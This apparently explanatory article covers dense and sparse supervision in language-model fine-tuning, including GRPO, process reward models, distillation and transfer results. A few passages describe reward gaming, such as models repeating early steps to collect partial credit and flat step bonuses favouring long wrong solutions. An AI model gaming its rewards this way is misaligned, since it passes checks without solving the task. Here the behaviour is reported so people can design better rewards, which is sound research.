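# How dense step-level supervision in fine-tuning affects generalisation and transfer

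## Dense and sparse training signals, and what counts as transfer

Fine-tuning takes a language model that has already learned to predict text and trains it further on a narrower task, such as mathematics or programming. In sparse supervision, also called outcome supervision, the model gets one verdict for the whole solution, for example from a program that compares the final answer with the answer key. In dense supervision, the feedback can differ from step to step within a solution, or even from token to token (a token is a word or word fragment, the unit in which the model produces text). This feedback can come from worked solutions to imitate, marks for each step, or a teacher model that grades every token. Giving the model hints during training is closely related to dense supervision.

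Dense feedback carries more information per solution than sparse feedback, and models often improve faster on the training problems with it. It is less clear whether this faster learning reduces transfer, meaning improvement on problems outside the training set.

Dense training signals can produce better results with less compute, but the gains may not transfer to new problems. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from an AI company, reproduces figures from the developers of the Qwen models. The developers' reinforcement learning run with sparse rewards took 17,920 GPU-hours and reached 67.6% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. Training with a teacher that graded every token took about 1,800 GPU-hours and reached 74.4%. In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) used another token-level method to train the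 model Qwen3-8B on programming problems. The model gained 23.1 points on the training problems but lost 2.5 on held-back problems, where training on outcomes alone gained 3.7.

### One problem, five signals

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, illustrate step labels with a short algebra problem. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? A solution takes four steps:

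1. Call the numerator x, so the denominator is 3x − 7.
2. Then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
3. Cross-multiplying gives 5x = 2(3x − 7), or 5x = 6x − 14.
4. So x = 14.

Suppose a model does the first two steps correctly but doesn't multiply the 7 by 2 in the third. It writes 5x = 6x − 7 and gets x = 7.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes no use of this attempt. The trainer takes the correct solution, from a person or from another model, and raises the probability of each of its tokens given the tokens before it. For a problem x and a solution with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss that training tries to make small is

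loss = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability the model assigns. A token to which the model already gives probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss; a token at 0.05 adds 3.0. If the model habitually multiplies only the first term in a bracket, much of the correction falls on the "14" in the third step.

An outcome reward gives the attempt a 0 because its answer is 7, not 14. That score doesn't distinguish the two good lines from the bad one. The reward can also be too generous, since a solution that just multiplies two of the numbers in the problem (7 × 2 = 14) earns a 1.

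With step rewards, the three steps are marked correct, correct and wrong. Lightman and colleagues supervised only up to the first mistake, so their step labels add only the location of the first error in a wrong solution. The labels add nothing for a correct solution, because marking the whole solution correct already implies that every step is sound, except with lucky answers like the one above.

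A token-level teacher is a second model that takes the student's attempt as input and computes, at each position, the probability it would have given the student's token. Here the penalty should peak at the "7" in the third line. The last line, x = 7, should receive little penalty because it follows from the line before. Thinking Machines show this pattern in a real case, a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The teacher penalised the tokens that opened the misleading phrases and barely penalised the wrong final answer. An outcome reward, by contrast, depends only on the final answer.

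Before the model attempts a problem, the trainer can give it a hint by adding a line to the prompt, such as a reminder that the 2 multiplies both terms, or by supplying the first two steps of the solution. A hint changes which solutions the model produces, but the result may still earn a single 0 or 1, so a hint is not dense feedback in the strict sense. It is also privileged information, meaning help that is available in training but not at test time. Self-distillation gives such information only to the teacher, which is a copy of the student whose prompt also contains, say, the reference solution. The student learns to match the teacher's token probabilities without the extra text in its own prompt.

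### From a verdict to an update

A reward of 0 or 1 does not yet specify how to change the model. Much current work on reasoning uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced along with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. GRPO samples a group of rollouts (solutions the model writes during training) for the same problem and compares each reward r with the others in the group:

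A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

The result, A, is the rollout's advantage. Training makes a rollout's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

If one of four rollouts for the fraction problem reaches the correct answer, 14, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. After normalisation, the correct rollout scores 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and each of the others scores −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. (Code that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by three instead of four, gives 1.5 and −0.5.) Every token in a rollout gets the same score. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* that a solution that sets the problem up correctly and slips at the end therefore loses credit for its good steps as well as its bad one.

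Comparing rollouts across the group reduces this problem somewhat. If all four rollouts open with the same line about 3x − 7, that line receives 1.73 once and −0.58 three times, which sums to zero, provided the loss weights tokens equally in long and short rollouts. A sound step is penalised overall when it occurs mainly in rollouts that fail for some other reason.

If all four rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the problem contributes no update. The same happens if all four succeed. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate how often this occurs. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, a group of G rollouts is unanimous with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. A problem solved one time in twenty therefore produces no update in 81% of groups of four and 66% of groups of eight. Across some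 215,000 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight. They also prove that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the group's standard deviation sets the scale of the update. This standard deviation is 0.43 for one success in four, 0.5 for an even split, and 0 for a unanimous group. Dr. GRPO, a well-known variant of GRPO, drops the division by the standard deviation, while DAPO, another variant, discards the unanimous groups and samples more.

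Dense feedback is most clearly useful here because a teacher can grade the tokens of four failed rollouts as easily as those of four successful ones. Step-level scores can also differ between a rollout that fails in the third line and one that fails in the first. In GRPO, a dense reward is added to the advantage shared by all tokens in a rollout, so credit varies within the rollout.

### Reward models, and whose text the model trains on

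Checking an answer against a key needs no model, but a reward model can judge a solution when there is no key or the work is unfinished. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines two kinds. An outcome reward model (ORM) takes a problem and a whole solution and outputs the probability that the final answer is correct. A process reward model (PRM) takes the problem, the steps so far and the next step, and outputs the probability that this next step is correct. To rank whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiply the step probabilities. If a PRM gives the steps of the faulty attempt 0.95, 0.95, 0.10 and 0.90, the attempt scores about 0.08, mainly because of the third step.

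Training a PRM requires step labels, which cost much more than an answer key. Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, divide the alternatives into automatic labelling and combinations of human and automatic labelling. One automatic method estimates a step's value by sampling continuations from it. Whether step labels are worth the expense depends partly on the purpose. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) recommends outcome feedback when a low rate of wrong answers is enough, because it needs fewer labels. When the reasoning must also be correct, the paper recommends process feedback or an approximation of it.

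Training methods also differ in where the training text comes from. On-policy training uses rollouts from the model in its current state. Off-policy training uses text from another source, such as a textbook, a stronger model or an older version of the same model. A model trained off-policy on the fraction problem may see only error-free solutions. If it then makes a mistake such as 5x = 6x − 7 at test time, it has had no practice in continuing from there.

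SFT on given solutions is off-policy, while GRPO is on-policy, at least in its basic form. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) is between the two. The model samples solutions, a program keeps those with the right answer, and SFT continues on them. From the group of four above, RFT would keep the one success and train on all its tokens with equal weight. It would discard the three failures, whereas GRPO would lower their probability.

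The term "dense" needs care because RFT and SFT on textbook solutions both have a loss target at every token, but they differ in how much information comes from outside the model. A textbook solution supplies a full derivation. In RFT, the model generates the tokens itself, and the only outside information is the judgment used to select them.

On-policy distillation combines the student's own rollouts with a teacher's token probabilities, and training shrinks the distance between the two models. The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions p and q it is

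KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)]

and it is zero when the two agree. Say that after "5x = 6x −" the student gives "7" a probability of 0.8 and "14" a probability of 0.2, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With the student as p, the divergence is 1.36; with the teacher as p, it is 1.15. The order matters because the first distribution decides which tokens count most. SFT amounts to minimising the version with the source of the solutions first. Thinking Machines put the student first, so that the penalty concentrates on what the student actually tends to write.

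### Four kinds of test

A model can improve on the fraction problem in ways that carry very different distances. Four kinds of test tell them apart:

- training problems, here the fraction problem itself;
- unseen problems of the same kind, for instance a fraction that equals 3/7 and whose denominator is 5 more than twice the numerator;
- harder or altered problems, such as the same equation inside a story about pupils in a school, or a version that leads to a quadratic;
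- other domains, such as a chemistry question or a program to write.

Researchers call a test in-distribution when its problems come from the same pool as the training problems, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when its problems differ from those in some stated way. Near transfer means gains on close variants of the training problems, while far transfer means gains on problems that share little with them.

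A model can improve on new test cases for its training problems without improving on new problems. The programming gain of 23.1 points that Adhinarta and colleagues measured came from SDPO, a self-distillation method. In SDPO's original evaluation, the model trained on every problem in a coding benchmark with half of each problem's test cases removed, and was then scored on the same problems with all their test cases. When Adhinarta and colleagues scored their own runs on withheld test cases for the training problems, 18.4 points of the gain remained, and the gain disappeared only on new problems. They suggest that a program that passes half of a problem's test cases usually passes the other half too.

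A gain on unseen problems of the same kind is also not enough to show far transfer, because problems from one pool share their format, vocabulary and often technique, and a model can benefit from any of these. In the same study, SDPO training on biology raised accuracy on held-out biology questions from 30.5% to 52.5%, but average accuracy across chemistry, materials science, physics and tool use fell by 12.8 points. GRPO reached nearly the same biology score, 51.0%, and gained 1.2 points on average in the other domains, a difference that testing only on held-out biology would have missed.

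Papers use labels such as "out-of-domain" for very different distances, so the label alone does not show how far training has transferred. *DeepSeekMath* trained with GRPO on English school and competition problems and counted every other benchmark as out-of-domain. The score on one of these, a set of Chinese school mathematics problems, rose from 84.6% to 88.8%. On the scale above, that gain belongs with altered problems, which are a shorter distance from the training data than physics is from biology. *The Generalization Spectrum* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests at five distances from each training problem instead of dividing tests into in-domain and out-of-domain.

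### What changes along with density

A trainer who switches from one signal to another seldom changes density alone.

| Method | Author of the solutions | Feedback within a solution | Outside information |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on given solutions | A person or another model | A target at every token | The full solution |
| RFT | The model itself, correct ones only | None beyond the verdict | Answer key |
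| GRPO with outcome reward | The model itself | None beyond the verdict | Answer key |
| GRPO with hints | The model itself, from an assisted start | None beyond the verdict | Answer key and hint |
| GRPO with step rewards | The model itself | A score for each step | Answer key and step scores |
| On-policy distillation | The model itself | A score for each token | A teacher model |
| Self-distillation | The model itself | A score for each token | Privileged text in the teacher's prompt |

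The source of the solutions is one confound. If SFT on textbook solutions transfers worse than GRPO, the cause may be the density of the targets or the fact that the model didn't write them. The source can matter by itself. *DeepSeekMath* compared RFT on samples from the starting model with RFT on samples from the current model throughout training, using the same filter for both. The two performed similarly early on, but the version with fresh samples later did clearly better.

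The effect of dense supervision can also depend on the teacher's information. In one self-distillation recipe for mathematics, the teacher, unlike the student, has the reference solution in its prompt and runs in "thinking mode", a setting in which Qwen3 models write long exploratory reasoning before they answer. Adhinarta and colleagues tested these two differences separately on Qwen3-8B. With thinking mode off at test time, the student averaged 19.3% on three competition sets before training and 33.1% after training against the full teacher. It averaged 19.5% after training against a teacher with only the reference solution, and 44.6% with a teacher that used only thinking mode. All three teachers gave equally dense feedback. The gain came from the teacher's style of reasoning, and the reference solution, which was supposed to produce the improvement, if anything reduced it.

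Accounting for compute can reverse the ranking of two methods. Singh and colleagues tested a step reward that requires extra sampling to score each step. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it led plain GRPO by 1.5 points after the same number of updates. But the extra samples made up 91% of all generated tokens, so a budget that allowed 584 updates of plain GRPO allowed only 50 with the step reward. The step reward ended 14.3 points behind at equal tokens and 7.8 points behind at equal training time. This result applies to one compute-heavy way of scoring steps. A teacher that grades tokens needs only a single pass over each rollout. Thinking Machines estimate that such grading raised an 8-billion-parameter model from 60% to about 70% on AIME'24 with between a ninth and a thirtieth of the compute that more SFT would have needed, though they extrapolated the SFT figure rather than measuring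 it in a training run.

A matched comparison holds one of these quantities equal across methods, and the choice of quantity determines what the result means. Matching on updates measures how much a model gains per training step, regardless of how much compute each step takes. Matching on tokens or GPU-hours measures how much it gains from a fixed amount of either. Zhang and colleagues match models on accuracy on the training problems, which isolates how much transfer accompanies a given amount of learning. Their comparison would not show whether one method reached that accuracy with a tenth of the tokens or GPU-hours.

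## Why step feedback speeds up learning

An outcome reward scores a whole rollout, so training needs many rollouts to separate the steps that lead to success from those that lead to failure. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and step feedback speeds up learning mainly by solving part of it in advance. Partial credit also helps when the model fails so often that a right-or-wrong reward gives it almost nothing to learn from.

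### The credit of a single step

A prefix is the beginning of a solution, up to some step. Its value is the probability that the model reaches the correct answer continuing from there. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) uses this definition for any process with a pass-or-fail result at the end, from mathematical reasoning to semiconductor manufacturing. A step's credit is the value after the step minus the value before it.

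Take the faulty attempt at the fraction problem, and suppose the model solves this problem one time in four. The values might run as follows:

| Point in the attempt | Value | Credit of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first step | 0.25 | |
| The denominator is 3x − 7 | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 5x = 6x − 7 (the slip) | 0 | −0.75 |
| x = 7 | 0 | 0 |

The credits add up to −0.25. Each value in the middle enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the last and the first remain. The last value is the outcome itself, 1 or 0, and therefore

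sum of credits = outcome − starting value

For a rollout that reaches the correct answer, 14, the credits add up to 0.75.

Before dividing by the standard deviation, GRPO uses the same total, because the group mean estimates the starting value. But GRPO gives every token the full −0.25, while step credits divide it among the steps. The two good steps get positive credit, which makes them more likely, and the slip gets a credit below −0.25.

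In reinforcement learning, a step's credit is usually called its advantage. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) defines the advantage of an action as its Q-value (the expected outcome after taking it) minus the value of the state before it. A step in a written solution only adds text, so its Q-value is the value of the longer prefix, and the definitions of credit and advantage agree.

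A step's credit can differ from its correctness. A model that checks its work might repair the slip, in which case the value after it would be above 0. A correct step can have negative credit, for example if it leads into algebra that this particular model handles badly. The human labels that Lightman and colleagues collected mark whether a step is right, which is only a rough guide to how much it helps the model.

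A reliable step score can reduce the number of rollouts needed to tell which of two steps is better. Suppose one opening line leads to the correct answer 50% of the time and another 25% of the time. With outcomes alone, it takes about 28 rollouts from each line before the gap is twice its standard error. If the rates are 52% and 50%, it takes about 5,000 from each. Most steps in long solutions make a small difference, so the second case is more typical. An accurate step score would show the difference in the first rollout, although estimating such scores by sampling can take more compute than it saves.

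### Step rewards that leave the goal unchanged

Adding step rewards can change what the model learns as well as how fast it learns. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when this happens. In their terms a policy is a rule for choosing the next action, which for a language model means its probabilities for the next piece of text. The best policy stays the best if the added reward for moving from state s to state s′ has the form

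F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the potential Φ is any function of the state, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. When γ = 1, the additions cancel along a solution just as the credits do, leaving the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. If every finished solution has the same potential, conventionally zero, every solution to a given problem receives the same total addition, so the additions can't move a wrong solution ahead of a right one.

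The potential doesn't have to be accurate, because it doesn't change which policy is best. A good one guides the learner early, though a bad one may slow it down. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that for learners that store Q-values, adding such rewards produces the same updates as starting from different initial Q-values. A good potential therefore gives these learners a head start. GRPO stores no Q-values, so the result applies to it only by analogy.

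Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward may make an inferior policy optimal. For example, if each correct step earns a flat bonus of 0.1 and the right answer earns 1, the correct four-step solution of the fraction problem earns 1.4, but a rambling solution with nineteen correct steps and a wrong answer earns 1.9.

Adding up the step probabilities from a process reward model (PRM) has the same weakness, because it favours long solutions made of safe steps. A trainer could instead reward the change in a learned score at each step. Errors in the intermediate scores would then cancel when the rewards are summed, but an error in the finished solution's score would remain unless the trainer replaced that score with the true outcome.

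Scaling each step's addition by a different factor or dropping the negative additions can also break the guarantee, because the middle values no longer cancel. Multiplying all the additions by one constant is harmless, because it only multiplies the potential. If a detour lowers the potential from 0.50 to 0.30 and the next step restores it, the two changes sum to zero. With negative additions removed, the model gains 0.20 each time it repeats the detour.

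Jia and colleagues reach a related result for rewards derived from outcomes. They prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as the step reward, because maximising total advantage is the same as maximising the outcome. If the trainer has to estimate the advantages, the bound includes an estimation error that grows with the length of the solution.

Q-values have no such guarantee. Jia and colleagues construct a task where the policy that maximises summed Q-values scores at least 1/3 below the best policy on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fraction problem, the Q-values after the faulty attempt's four steps are 0.50, 0.75, 0 and 0, which sum to 1.25. A correct solution by an unpromising route, with values of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 1, sums to only 1.20. Summing Q-values therefore rewards a model for spending time in promising positions, whether or not it solves the problem.

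Even where the guarantee holds, it applies only to the best policy for the training task. Real training runs don't reach that policy, and two models that solve every training problem may still perform differently on new ones.

### How much data outcomes require

Theorists have reached different conclusions about whether outcome supervision needs far more data than process supervision. The answer depends largely on how much the solutions overlap.

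Jia and colleagues consider a fixed collection of solutions, each with only a total reward. Their method fits a function that assigns a reward to each step, chosen so that the sums match the known totals as closely as possible. It then passes these estimated step rewards to any algorithm that needs them. For n solutions of H steps each, the error in judging a new policy is at most of the order of

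H^(3/2) × √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the probability that the bound fails. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some state and how often the policy that produced the data did. With C fixed, doubling the length of solutions multiplies the data needed by up to eight, which is polynomial growth. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is no harder statistically than process supervision, up to such polynomial factors.

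Totals are enough when many solutions pass through the same state, with different beginnings and different continuations. In a single solution, an early overestimate can cancel a later underestimate and leave the total looking right. For the totals to be right across many solutions, the errors have to cancel in every combination of beginning and continuation, which is possible only if the early error is nearly the same for every way of reaching the state. Errors of this kind behave like a potential and do little harm.

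The argument requires different solutions to share states. In token-by-token generation, the state is all the text written so far, so once two solutions differ, they never share a state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in their analysis of a method for training on preferences, that coverage of single actions then reduces to coverage of whole solutions. If a new policy doubles the probability of each of 100 tokens, C is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and the bound is useless in practice. Their result also assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that the data come from a fixed source, whereas GRPO samples new rollouts as it trains.

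One solution is to treat texts with the same mathematical content as one state, for example all those that have reached 5x = 6x − 14. Emadi does this but gets a much less favourable result. He assumes that each later step makes it harder to tell whether an earlier step was good or bad, so that at most a fraction η < 1 of the signal remains after each step. Suppose a partial solution is either on track or off track, and each new step has a 5% chance of switching it from one to the other. Then η is (1 − 2 × 0.05)², or 0.81, and after 20 steps only 1.5% of the signal is left.

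To tell from outcomes whether step t of H was good or bad, with a total error rate of at most ε, a learner needs at least

n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(H − t) · Δ²)

outcomes, where Δ² measures how far apart the good and the bad version are right after the step. The requirement grows exponentially with the number of steps still to come. With η = 0.9, Δ² = 0.1 and a million outcomes, Emadi calculates that a learner can judge steps up to about 110 steps before the end. With η = 0.7, the limit is about 32. Doubling the number of outcomes adds fewer than seven steps in the first case. Emadi places his setting outside the reach of Jia and colleagues' theorem because there the coverage coefficient grows exponentially with length.

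Emadi's bound applies to judging one early step, not to improving the model overall. The decay that makes an early step hard to judge from the outcome also limits how much that step affects the outcome. At the edge of the 110-step limit, replacing a bad step with a good one changes the success rate by at most about 0.05 percentage points. A model trained on outcomes can therefore improve considerably before such steps matter, although many small losses can add up in a long solution.

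*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports both sides of this disagreement when the learner collects its own data. It shows that outcome feedback allows efficient learning under a coverage condition, but it also proves an exponential gap between outcome and per-step feedback.

### Worked chains and final answers

Worked solutions raise a different statistical question because they show the learner what to write instead of scoring what it wrote. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) considers a fixed rule that produces each token from the text before it. Applying the rule T times yields a chain whose last token is the answer. The learner knows a family of possible rules and has to find one that gives the right answers. It sees either complete chains or only problems and answers, and in both cases it is tested on its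 final answers to new problems from the same source.

The number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension d of the family of rules, which measures its richness as the largest number of inputs on which the rules can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. Joshi and colleagues prove that with complete chains of T tokens, this number grows at most in proportion to d log T. With answers only, it can grow in proportion to dT. For some families, every learning method has some rule on which, given fewer than dT/2 examples, its error is at least 25% with a probability of at least 0.8. If d is 10 and chains have 1,000 tokens, dT/2 is 5,000 examples. Complete chains help because a chain of 1,000 tokens shows the rule being applied 1,000 times, while the answer shows only the end result.

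Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, remove the logarithm from this result. They show that for any family with a finite VC dimension, the number of complete chains needed doesn't depend on T. With answers only, the number of examples needed can grow with T at almost any rate between constant and linear, depending on the family, so the large gap that Joshi and colleagues found is a worst case. For a family with a finite number of rules, Joshi and colleagues' bound is the same for chains and answers. Chains may still help there by making it computationally feasible to find a rule that fits.

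Both papers assume that one deterministic rule from the known family produced all the chains. Textbook solutions written by many people, or samples from a stronger model, don't fit this assumption well. A student model may also be unable to reproduce the process that generated its training chains.

None of these theorems predicts transfer. Joshi et al. and Hanneke et al. measure error on fresh problems from the training distribution, which at most corresponds to unseen problems of the same kind. Jia et al. and Emadi study how much data it takes to judge policies or steps within a fixed task. A model that learns to cross-multiply and one that learns a shortcut for fraction problems phrased in one way could both reach zero error on the training distribution with the same number of examples.

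### Problems the model almost never solves

With a right-or-wrong reward, even a perfect method of credit assignment needs some successes to work with. If the model solves a problem 3.5% of the time, about 25% of groups of eight rollouts will contain at least one success. If it solves the problem 0.5% of the time, only about 4% will. Partial credit is one remedy for this failure of exploration, and hints are another.

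Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, examined the problem with a deliberately simple task. The model had to produce one particular film quotation. The sparse reward paid out only for the exact words, less a deduction for extra text. The dense reward was based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes that would turn the output into the quotation. Clay and colleagues tested four models that differed in how often they produced the quotation before reinforcement learning:

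| Model | Before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The models also differ in size and generation, so the table alone doesn't show that the starting rate made the difference. Clay and colleagues have better evidence that it did. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on the quotation until the model produced it 14% of the time, and training with sparse rewards then raised that rate to 98.7%. Partial credit doesn't always work, since Qwen3-8B (last row) never produced the quotation under either reward.

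One drawback of partial credit is that it leaves little incentive to correct small errors, since an output with one wrong letter still earns about 0.985 under the edit-distance reward. Clay and colleagues suggest that this is why the fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B matched the exact words less often with the dense reward than with the sparse one.

The second task was an AIME 2025 competition problem, which asks how many integer pairs (x, y) between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it in 3.92% of samples before training. Sparse reward raised this to 10.2% and dense reward to 92.2%. Sparse reward had succeeded on the quotation task from a lower starting rate, 3.52%, so there is no single starting rate below which sparse rewards fail.

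Clay and colleagues built the dense reward for this one problem. A 32-billion-parameter language model read each finished rollout and checked five milestones, from setting up the factorisation to subtracting the duplicate at the origin. The milestones were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, with more for later ones so that the model being trained would gain little by stopping early. The correct answer earned 1, and an answer of 118, which comes from forgetting to subtract the duplicate, earned 0.6. Clay and colleagues also deducted 0.3 for repeating steps without making progress, because models trained on dense rewards often repeat early steps that earn partial credit. Rewards without the potential-based form can be expected to cause this kind of distortion.

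In both tasks, each rollout still received a single score, so the rewards were not strictly dense and didn't assign credit to individual steps. They helped by scoring failed rollouts with the right factorisation above those without it. The experiments are good evidence that partial credit can overcome failed exploration, but they don't test the finer credit assignment that step rewards offer.

These results also don't measure transfer. In the mathematics experiment, the model was trained and tested on the same single problem, with a reward that contained an outline of the solution. Clay and colleagues describe the result as complex generalisation because the model combined partial steps into solutions that differed from the reference. Another version of the model, which they had first trained to avoid the correct answer, stayed at 0% even with the dense reward, but its average reward rose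 to about 0.6, the reward for the answer 118.

In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a video-generating model to draw solutions to puzzles and tested it on 1,000 new puzzles of each type. On mazes, the model started at 66.1%. A right-or-wrong reward raised this to 72.9%, and a reward with partial credit did no better, at 72.2%. On FlowFree, a puzzle about connecting coloured dots, the model started at 2.4%. The right-or-wrong reward left it at 2.5% after 1,000 training steps, while partial credit raised it to 7.9%, so the benefit of partial credit carried over to new puzzles of the same kind. On a separate benchmark of other visual reasoning tasks, the model trained with partial credit averaged 60.2, but Zhu and colleagues report no score for a model trained with the right-or-wrong reward.

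## Worked solutions as training targets

SFT on worked solutions has a reputation for transferring badly. Much of that reputation comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025), which compared SFT with reinforcement learning (RL) on a card game and a navigation task. Later studies reproduced the failures and traced most of them to narrow training data or to solutions the model would hardly ever have written itself.

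### What the loss rewards

SFT trains a model to reproduce one particular solution. Suppose the training data solve the fraction problem with x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, as above. A student could also write the fraction as 2k/5k, which gives 5k = 6k − 7, so k = 7 and the numerator is 14. Both solutions would get the same outcome reward. SFT raises the probability of the one in the training data, and since the probabilities at any position add up to 1, the tokens that would start the other solution lose probability. The same happens with wording. If the data have "Let the numerator be x", a model that would have written "Call the numerator x" is corrected even though the algebra is the same.

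Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite the SFT update as an RL update:

∇ log π(s | x) = E [ 1(y = s) / π(y | x) × ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here s is the given solution, and the average E runs over solutions y sampled from the model. The term 1(y = s) is 1 for an exact copy and 0 otherwise, and ∇ is the direction in which to change the model's parameters. An RL update has the same form, with the reward in place of the fraction. SFT therefore works like RL that rewards only exact copies, with the reward divided by the model's probability of producing the copy. If the model would write the given solution one time in a thousand, the reward is multiplied by a thousand. Wu and colleagues call this implicit reward sparse because only an exact copy earns it, even though the SFT loss has a target at every token.

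They attribute much of SFT's poor generalisation to the division and cancel it by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability, p. Under plain SFT, the push on a token's raw score (the number from which the model computes its probability) is 1 − p, which is 0.95 for a token with probability 0.05 and 0.10 for one with probability 0.9. The correction changes the push to p(1 − p), or about 0.05 and 0.09 for the same tokens, so unexpected tokens no longer dominate the update.

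Wu and colleagues trained several models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions, using both the plain SFT loss and the corrected one. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.9% on five mathematics benchmarks before training, 18.0% after plain SFT and 31.6% after training with the corrected loss. On the olympiad benchmark, plain SFT lowered the score from 15.9% to 12.6%, while the corrected loss raised it to 27.1%. Both losses apply to every token of the same solutions, so density can't explain the difference.

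The size of the benefit depends on the model, though. For Llama-3.2-3B the corrected loss beat plain SFT by only 1.4 points. The correction should also slow learning where the model is confidently wrong. A model that gives the correct "14" in the fraction problem a probability of 0.05 will learn little from seeing it.

### Changed rules

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on worked solutions to multiplication problems, with every intermediate step written out. Accuracy was nearly perfect for numbers of the trained sizes but collapsed for larger ones. They argued that the model had learned to match pieces of calculation from its training data without learning the general procedure. Training on answers alone also failed outside the trained sizes, so the written steps didn't cause the failure.

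Chu and colleagues compared SFT directly with RL. In their card game, the model has to combine the values of four playing cards into a formula that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where every hand contained at least one of them. In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through a city. Training used compass directions such as "north", and the test used relative ones such as "left". The prompt always included the rule in force. Both tasks had a text version and a version with images.

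Chu and colleagues started every run from the same Llama-3.2-Vision-11B model after a first round of SFT, then trained it further with either SFT or RL, using equal compute for each. They also tested changes in appearance by training on black cards and testing on red ones, and by training on New York routes and testing on routes around the world.

| Test | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
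| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation in text, new directions | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation with images, new directions | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

The figures for new directions are the share of individual moves that were correct. On the trained rules, SFT did about as well as RL except on cards shown as images, where no SFT run exceeded a success rate of about 30%.

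These results are weak evidence about dense feedback, because the SFT targets weren't worked solutions. For the card game, the target was a short record of the cards, their values and a finished formula, with none of the search behind it. In the navigation task, the RL runs had the denser reward. Chu and colleagues call their rewards outcome-based, but the model earned 1 point for each correct move and lost 1 for each wrong one. This was step-level feedback by the definition used here, and the RL-trained model transferred well.

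The largest drops were also in tasks the model could already do. Before the extra training, it chose 80.8% of moves correctly with relative directions, and SFT reduced that to 1.3%. RL's gains on the new rules were much smaller than SFT's losses. In the card game, RL's gains depended on a checker that let the model try again after a wrong formula. RL added 6.0 points on the new card values with ten attempts per problem, but 0.5 with a single attempt.

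Matching SFT and RL on compute also gave SFT more opportunity to overfit. RL uses much of its compute to sample rollouts, so an SFT run with the same compute trains on about three times as many tokens, according to Chu and colleagues' formula for the card game.

To test whether more varied data would help, Chu and colleagues added failed attempts and the checker's messages to the prompts of the card-game examples. Accuracy on the changed rule still fell with SFT, and they concluded that memorisation comes from SFT itself and not from its data. But this experiment varied only the record of earlier attempts. The rule in the prompt was the same in every example, so a model could ignore it and still fit the training data.

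RL failed when it started from the base model, whose rambling answers the checker couldn't score. It also couldn't restore accuracy on the new directions after a long round of SFT had reduced it to below 1%.

### Varied prompts and written reasoning

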